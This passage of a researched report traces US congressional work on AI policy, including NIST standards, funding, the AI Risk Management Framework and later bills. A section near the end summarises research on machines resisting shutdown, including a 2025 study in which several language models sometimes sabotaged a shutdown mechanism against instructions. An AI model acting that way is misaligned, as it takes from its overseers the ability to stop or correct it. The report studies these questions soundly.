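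The House passed the bill on May 11, 2022, by 401 to 19, MeriTalk reported. It reached the Senate the next day but got no further, according to ProPublica's *Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act* (2021). Stevens tried again in the next Congress with Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, and the House passed their version by 354 to 36, according to the Benton Institute's *House Passes the Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*.

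### Technical standards and China

Much of this legislation relied on NIST and on voluntary standards, so its effect depended on a process that few members of Congress followed. Usually, a company or other interested party first proposes a standard to a standards body. Experts from industry, universities and government then draft the text and revise it until they reach broad agreement. Companies then decide whether to use the standard.

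A private nonprofit, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), rather than the federal government, represents the United States at the two main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies can also form a consortium around a single technology. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who had represented more than 150 standards organizations, said a consortium can work faster and add product testing and marketing. American companies usually lead these groups and choose their partners, so their technology ends up in the standard and stays there for years.

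Trump's 2019 order directed NIST to plan the federal role in AI standards, and NIST released the plan that August. Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, said in 2022 that the plan identified areas for AI standards work and stressed federal agencies' involvement. By 2022 the Chinese government had published its own strategy. Randy Feenstra of Iowa, by then the ranking member of Stevens's subcommittee, said China wanted to set the world's standards for the next generation of technology by 2035.

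#### The March 2022 hearing

Stevens held a hearing on standards on March 17, 2022. The transcript is in the House Science Committee's *Setting the Standards* (2023). She argued that Chinese and European ambitions were legitimate as long as the best technical idea won. She objected to tactics such as coordinated voting, in which a country's delegates push through an inferior standard to help their own industry. She also warned that if the United States responded by restricting participation or asserting more government control, it would "almost certainly come back to bite us".

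Feenstra took a harder tone on China but also defended the industry-led system. Mary Saunders of ANSI said that China's growing participation at ISO and IEC had not yet threatened American influence. ANSI had encouraged China to take part because China might otherwise develop its own standards.

Updegrove described a restriction that backfired. The Commerce Department had put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which limits what American firms may supply to listed companies. The rules had no clear exemption for standards work. Some standards bodies concluded that Huawei could stay, while American companies decided they could not safely attend. RISC-V, a foundation that develops open chip designs, left the United States because its foreign members no longer felt comfortable in an American organization.

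This is good evidence against one badly designed rule, but weaker evidence for leaving the system alone. The panel was unlikely to argue for changing it. The four witnesses were NIST's acting director, a former NIST official now at ANSI, a Cisco executive and a lawyer for standards bodies. Stevens asked whether they had concerns about how NIST coordinated federal standards work, and none did.

Provisions in a Senate bill would have given the State Department and a Commerce Department telecommunications agency more control over American participation in some international standards bodies (Thomas and Schwarber, 2022, *Science Committee Rejects 'Heavy-Handed' Strategies for International Technical Standards*). Stevens thought this would weaken NIST. Witnesses supported her position, arguing that NIST had technical expertise the other agencies lacked. Her committee also stood to lose influence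 if the work moved elsewhere, because it was the only House committee with jurisdiction over NIST.

#### When to write a standard for AI

Stevens used her second round of questions to ask whether the United States should adopt the metric system, and did not ask about AI. Feenstra asked how to avoid setting standards for AI and quantum technology too early or too late. Saunders recommended that government fund measurement research first, so that a later standard would have a solid basis.

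Bill Foster asked whether political pressure might lead governments to set standards too soon. Alissa Cooper of Cisco agreed and gave bias measurement in AI as an example of something governments should not rush to standardize. She preferred to wait until companies were ready to bring a technology to market and could judge what a standard needed to do.

Cooper's reasoning works well for Wi-Fi, because a company sells more devices if they connect to everyone else's. A company has less reason to develop a standard test for bias, which may reveal that its product works badly for some customers. That finding hurts the company and mostly benefits other people. Buolamwini's audit came from university researchers, years after the products went on sale. The case for public money and a deadline is therefore stronger for bias tests than for most of the standards the witnesses discussed, and Congress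 had already told NIST in the AI Initiative Act to support work on such tests.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

Two weeks after the hearing, the House prepared to negotiate with the Senate over their rival competitiveness bills. Stevens controlled half the time in the one-hour debate on instructing the House negotiators, according to the Congressional Record's *Motion to Instruct Conferees on H.R. 4521, America COMPETES Act of 2022* (2022). In August, President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, best known for supporting semiconductor manufacturing.

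At her September 2022 hearing, Stevens said she was "proud to secure trustworthy AI provisions" in the law, according to the House Science Committee transcript, but she didn't identify them. A year later she used the more modest phrase "worked to include". Johnson named one provision, under which NSF would have to require ethics statements in award proposals so that researchers considered how their work might affect society. In the 2020 Act, Congress had asked only for a report on the options. Johnson did not credit the change to Stevens or anyone else.

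Stevens and Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, also said they had led the development of the main provisions on international standards, in a statement preserved as Vote Smart's *Science Committee Leaders Lofgren and Stevens Applaud Biden Announcement of Standards Strategy*. The claim is plausible because Stevens had sponsored the NIST for the Future Act, which the House had included in its side of the negotiations. That bill contained a trial programme of grants to help small businesses and universities take part in standards bodies. However, the statement comes from the two people it credits, and many people contribute to large bills.

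In her spoken remarks that September, Stevens seemed to include her privacy bill in the CHIPS and Science Act. Her prepared text treated the two as separate and correctly described the privacy bill as still waiting for the Senate.

### Money and deadlines

The AI Initiative Act authorized about $6.35 billion over five years, slightly less than the nearly $6.5 billion reported in *The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act Could Strengthen U.S. AI Leadership* (McLaughlin, 2020) for the original bill. The sums below are in millions of dollars, by fiscal year.

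| Agency | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSF | 868.0 | 911.4 | 957.0 | 1,004.8 | 1,055.1 | 4,796.3 |
| Energy Department | 200.0 | 214.0 | 229.0 | 245.0 | 262.2 | 1,150.1 |
| NIST | 64.0 | 70.4 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 390.7 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 10.0 | – | – | – | – | 10.0 |

NSF's share was about three-quarters and NIST's about 6%, although NIST had to write the risk framework, document good practice for data sets and work on international standards. Congress still had to appropriate all of this money. It made the research institutes explicitly subject to "the availability of funds", but the deadline for NIST's framework applied regardless of how much Congress appropriated.

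In March 2022, more than a year after the Act passed, Stevens said that NIST "simply does not have the resources or the staff" to engage fully in international standards work. Her NIST for the Future Act would have raised the agency's laboratory budget by more than 18% that year and doubled it over a decade. The committee's report on the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022) put NIST's total for fiscal 2022 at $1.409 billion. But the bill was another authorization, so it would not have provided the money.

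As of December 2026, the Initiative still has a legal basis because Congress set it to expire on January 1, 2031. Its White House office's duties last until the same date, and the advisory committee must report at least once every three years. The computing task force had to dissolve 90 days after its final report, which left others to create a permanent shared resource. NSF's trial of faster grants reached its five-year limit in January 2026, after which the director could continue it.

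The Act's suggested budgets ended with fiscal 2025. Congress can still fund the programmes, but agencies can no longer cite a figure in the Act. In late 2026, with a funding deadline of December 11, Senate appropriators proposed modest increases for NSF, unlike the House, according to FYI, the American Institute of Physics news service. A June 2026 bill would amend the Act to establish a national AI centre. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9363* (2026) lists the bill as awaiting action in the House Science Committee.

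## The September 2022 hearing on managing AI risk, and what followed

On September 29, 2022, four months before NIST was due to publish its framework for managing AI risk, Stevens held a hearing on the harm AI was doing and how to prevent it. According to the House Science Committee transcript, she said researchers had shown that systems making decisions about credit and housing could be biased against already disadvantaged communities. She also listed benefits, such as earlier detection of disease and the self-driving vehicles Michigan's automakers were developing. She proposed to "encourage" developers to be thoughtful and to create the tools, methods and standards that would make AI trustworthy.

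Charles Isbell, dean of computing at Georgia Tech, explained how this kind of harm can arise. Most states use automated risk scores somewhere in their criminal justice systems. The scores are supposed to predict whether a person will commit another crime, but they predict whether that person will be arrested and convicted again. Isbell warned that confusing the two can create a feedback loop. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will arrest more of its residents. The software will then rate people from that neighbourhood as riskier, which seems to justify the patrols.

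### How the framework works

Randy Feenstra asked Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, how one framework could apply to many industries. She gave the example of a cancer-screening tool. Accuracy comes first, she said, but a hospital also needs to know whether the tool works worse for some groups of patients, whether someone could attack it, and whether an outsider could extract patients' data from the model. She added that the tool should also explain why it found a cancer, and that a doctor, a technician and a patient each need a different explanation.

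NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) sorts this work into four functions. A hospital using Tabassi's tool might apply them like this:

- Govern: managers decide who is responsible for the tool, who can withdraw it, and how staff should report problems. This continues for as long as the hospital uses AI.
- Map: staff write down what the tool is for, which patients it will screen, and what a missed cancer or a false alarm would do to them.
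- Measure: staff test the tool for the problems Tabassi listed, and keep testing it after they start using it.
- Manage: managers decide which risks to fix first, whether the benefits justify the remaining ones, and what to do if the tool gets worse.

Suppose the hospital tests the tool on 1,000 patients who have cancer, 900 from one ethnic group and 100 from another. The tool finds 855 cancers in the larger group and 70 in the smaller one. It detects 92.5% of the cancers overall, but misses 30% in the smaller group and 5% in the larger. An overall average also hid a gap between groups in the face analysis software Buolamwini tested. A hospital that mapped its patients first would know to measure the groups separately.

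NIST leaves each organization, in this case the hospital, to decide how big a gap is acceptable. This makes the framework flexible enough for banks and car companies, but it also means two hospitals could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool.

### Should the rules stay voluntary?

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised NIST for consulting companies thoroughly. When Jerry McNerney asked whether business would support a law regulating AI, Crenshaw said that "prescriptive regulation" was premature and that NIST should finish its work first. He made an exception for consumer privacy, where he wanted a national standard. He also argued that voluntary guidelines can be enforced to some extent, because agencies can act against a company that falsely claims to follow one. Agencies can do this, but a company can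 avoid that risk by not claiming to follow the guidelines.

Don Beyer asked whether it was "naive to think that we can make this voluntary indefinitely". Tabassi replied that organizations would adopt the framework if they found it valuable, and that those who had helped write it would be more willing to use it. She reminded him that NIST is not a regulator. Beyer said he knew that, and that the question would eventually come back to Congress because of the dangers.

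Navrina Singh ran Credo AI, a start-up that helps companies monitor their AI systems. She said her clients wanted to be open about how their systems performed, because this won customers' trust, but were reluctant to publish reports when they didn't know how competitors would compare. She wanted government standards that could "mandate disclosures". Her company stood to gain from such a rule, but her argument is a good one. The first company to publish its error rates may look worse than rivals that publish nothing, and requiring every company to publish would let customers compare them all.

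Isbell made a similar argument about security and privacy. University researchers had developed methods such as differential privacy, but he said companies had not deployed many of them, largely because they had little incentive to. He thought developers would use these methods when the market or government policy required them for a system to be adopted. When Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, asked where people should turn if someone misused their data, Isbell said the legal system had to provide a remedy because industry and universities would not do so by themselves.

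Ross raised another problem the voluntary process had not settled. Image generators were being trained on artists' work without permission or payment and then competing with those artists. Tabassi said NIST had received comments about this and would discuss it in future drafts.

Bill Foster doubted that any set of rules could keep up. He said that a program that calculates credit scores from fixed data has a limited range of behaviour, but one that learns by interacting with other intelligent agents has a vastly larger range. He asked whether the discussion was converging. Isbell said it wasn't, because the problems were growing exponentially and the solutions linearly, though he thought progress was still possible. Singh was more hopeful, as long as people wrote standards for particular uses.

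#### Where Stevens stood

Stevens asked Crenshaw whether companies were using NIST's standards work. When he said that American businesses needed better representation at international standards bodies, she asked if he was suggesting more investment. He said he meant more participation.

In her second round of questions, Stevens said companies were being criticized because they "haven't self-regulated" and lacked an ethical component. She asked how to find a balance and whether company boards could help. Crenshaw said senior executives should be involved, and that some companies and the Cleveland Clinic had hired ethicists. Singh said that even companies trying to regulate themselves did not know what good looked like, and that government should help define it. Stevens added that people in the past had also been wrong about what was good.

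Stevens didn't say whether she agreed with Crenshaw or Singh about mandatory rules. Her questions show that she saw the weakness of self-regulation, but the policies she promoted at the hearing were research, standards and voluntary guidance.

Her questions about education were more specific. Georgia Tech had required computer science students to take an ethics course for about 30 years, but Isbell said they usually left it until their last semester. The college had recently made it a prerequisite for a year-long design project in the third year, so students now took it before their introductory courses in AI and machine learning. Teachers of later courses could then ask them about the consequences of what they built. Stevens had also asked how he was assessing whether this worked, but he didn't answer that part, and she didn't ask again.

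### Sherman's questions about a successor species

Brad Sherman, who had asked about self-aware AI in 2019, joined the hearing as a guest. He entered into the record an article he had written 22 years earlier about engineers creating a successor to humanity. He said his questions concerned the second half of the century, and asked what anyone was doing to prevent or monitor for general intelligence, self-awareness, and what he called ambition or a survival instinct. He suspected the successor would be biological, because even a worm seemed to care if someone tried to kill it, while the smartest computers did not care if someone unplugged them.

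Tabassi said nobody could tell when or if general AI would arrive, and that she knew of no such research at her NIST laboratory. Isbell knew of no large research agenda aimed at preventing general intelligence, partly because "we have no idea how to get there from here." He said researchers framed the work in simpler terms of preventing harm, rather than in terms of self-awareness or survival. Sherman concluded that nobody seemed worried about the problems of the later 21st century.

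#### What researchers had already published

By 2022, a small research field had been working for years on part of Sherman's question and had studied the survival instinct directly. Its researchers mostly wanted to make very capable systems safe rather than prevent general intelligence.

They began from the idea that a machine doesn't need to fear death to resist being turned off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine keeps running. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2021) proved a version of this mathematically, showing that in certain simplified environments the best strategy for most possible goals involves avoiding shutdown. Sherman's worm comparison therefore missed a way that a computer without feelings could acquire something like ambition.

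*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explores how to design an agent that lets people correct it or turn it off. One idea was to adjust the agent's rewards so that it scores equally well whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. It then has no reason to prevent or cause the press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to make sure any new systems it builds will obey the button. None of the proposals examined in the paper met all its requirements.

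Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found a partial answer in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that, as far as it knows, is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is (10 − 6) / 2 = 2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. If it waits and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the expected value is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the owner able to switch it off.

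This depends on the robot being unsure and the owner choosing well. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if it expects the owner to make mistakes, it may do better by ignoring the owner.

Isbell was right that the field wasn't large. That same month, McAleese (2022) estimated in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* that there were about 300 full-time technical researchers worldwide. But Sherman left the hearing with too bleak a picture of the field. None of the four witnesses specialized in this work, and nobody reminded him that OpenAI's Jack Clark had described the company's safety team to him three years earlier.

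#### Stevens's reply

Stevens went directly to her questions about ethics and self-regulation, and returned to Sherman only in her closing remarks. She recalled that as a student she had been "so possessed" by the Turing test and had thought it would be the central question. She said Sherman had come close to it, then added, "are we worried about replacing humanity? No". She said the real subject was what Isbell had said about changing culture, which Congress could influence through its laws.

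Stevens improvised these remarks at the end of a long morning, and she was partly describing the hearing's subject, so they are weak evidence of a considered view on AGI. She also said that AI raised "meta challenges" beyond harm, although her examples concerned getting unions, companies and environmental groups to cooperate. Even so, she had heard a direct question about losing control of AI, learned that her witnesses knew of little work on it, and set the question aside. She didn't ask whether NSF or NIST, the agencies she oversaw, should fund such work.

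#### Sherman's timetable in 2026

Sherman asked the right question but was probably wrong about the date by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that the model Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for AI research more efficiently than the best of 24 human experts. The forecasts could still be too early, but few people would now see this as an issue for the second half of the century.

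His remark about unplugging computers also looks less convincing now. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave AI models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere. They may just have been trying to finish the task, which is the sort of behaviour the earlier theory predicted, so the result doesn't show that they wanted to survive.

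Members of Congress and company executives now openly discuss the possibility of losing control of AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to his party's Senate leaders asking them to consider banning such self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

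### What became of the framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In July 2024 it added a supplement on generative AI. The supplement covers 12 risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST lists the revision as in progress. The instruction could weaken the framework's advice on harmful bias, the risk Stevens had emphasized most, but it doesn't cancel the 2020 Act's requirements on fairness.

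In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but existing legal definitions stayed the same for the time being, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. NIST renamed its AI topic page, but the page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name, along with plans for a critical infrastructure version. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes newer work on responding when systems fail, are misused or take unintended actions. NIST found that it needed to update its incident response guidance and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

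#### Who uses it

Evidence of adoption is patchy. Microsoft promised in July 2023 to implement the framework, and other companies cite it in their policies. But organizations don't have to tell NIST whether they use it, so there is no reliable count, and a citation doesn't prove that a company changed or stopped a risky product.

State legislators have given companies stronger reasons to use the NIST framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the framework or an equivalent one. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Texas has offered a similar defence since January 2026 to companies that discover a violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI supplement. A 2025 Montana law requires operators of critical infrastructure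 controlled by AI to have a risk policy that takes account of the framework or a comparable standard.

These laws provide some of the incentive that Isbell wanted, without making every company follow NIST's advice. They might not last, because Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a federal bill that would override many state AI laws (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

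#### Congress returns to Beyer's question

The Science Committee has mostly kept to voluntary measures. On June 25, 2026, it approved bills that would have NIST develop voluntary resources for documenting AI models and a voluntary programme for tracking their flaws. It also unanimously approved a bill that would put NIST's AI centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden, into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for the centre, up from at most $10 million that Congress had provided for 2026. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported.

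Other members want to impose obligations. According to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI. Singh had asked for similar disclosure, but for AI much more generally. Beyer co-sponsored a 2024 bill to make federal agencies follow NIST's framework, but it did not pass. In September 2026 he and Trahan led a group urging House leaders to act on AI immediately (Representative Trahan's office, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

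### Stevens as ranking member

Republicans won the House in November 2022, and Stevens became the subcommittee's ranking member. In her prepared statement for a joint hearing on AI risk in October 2023, she said she was pleased with the framework and wanted more major AI companies to adopt it "as a baseline". She asked how NIST planned to promote it and how the agency would adapt its advice to different uses, since a financial system and a chatbot have different risks.

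Stevens said the risks were "not just the hypothetical but very much the here and now", which was close to her position a year earlier. But she now put more weight on testing and on the shortage of people in government and business who understood AI risk. In 2022 she had presented standards mainly as a way to help developers build trustworthy products. Now she also treated measurement as preparation for regulation, saying "It's very hard to regulate what you can't measure", though she didn't propose any particular rule.

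In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, came to the subcommittee to defend the Action Plan, which had ordered the changes to NIST's framework. Democrats asked him how losses of federal staff would affect the plan, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). Stevens began her prepared statement with Michigan manufacturing and the need to protect American workers, and argued that nobody could discuss the future of manufacturing without discussing NIST. She still supported the agency, but she now opened with industrial competitiveness and jobs, whereas in 2022 she had opened with the harm that untested AI could do.
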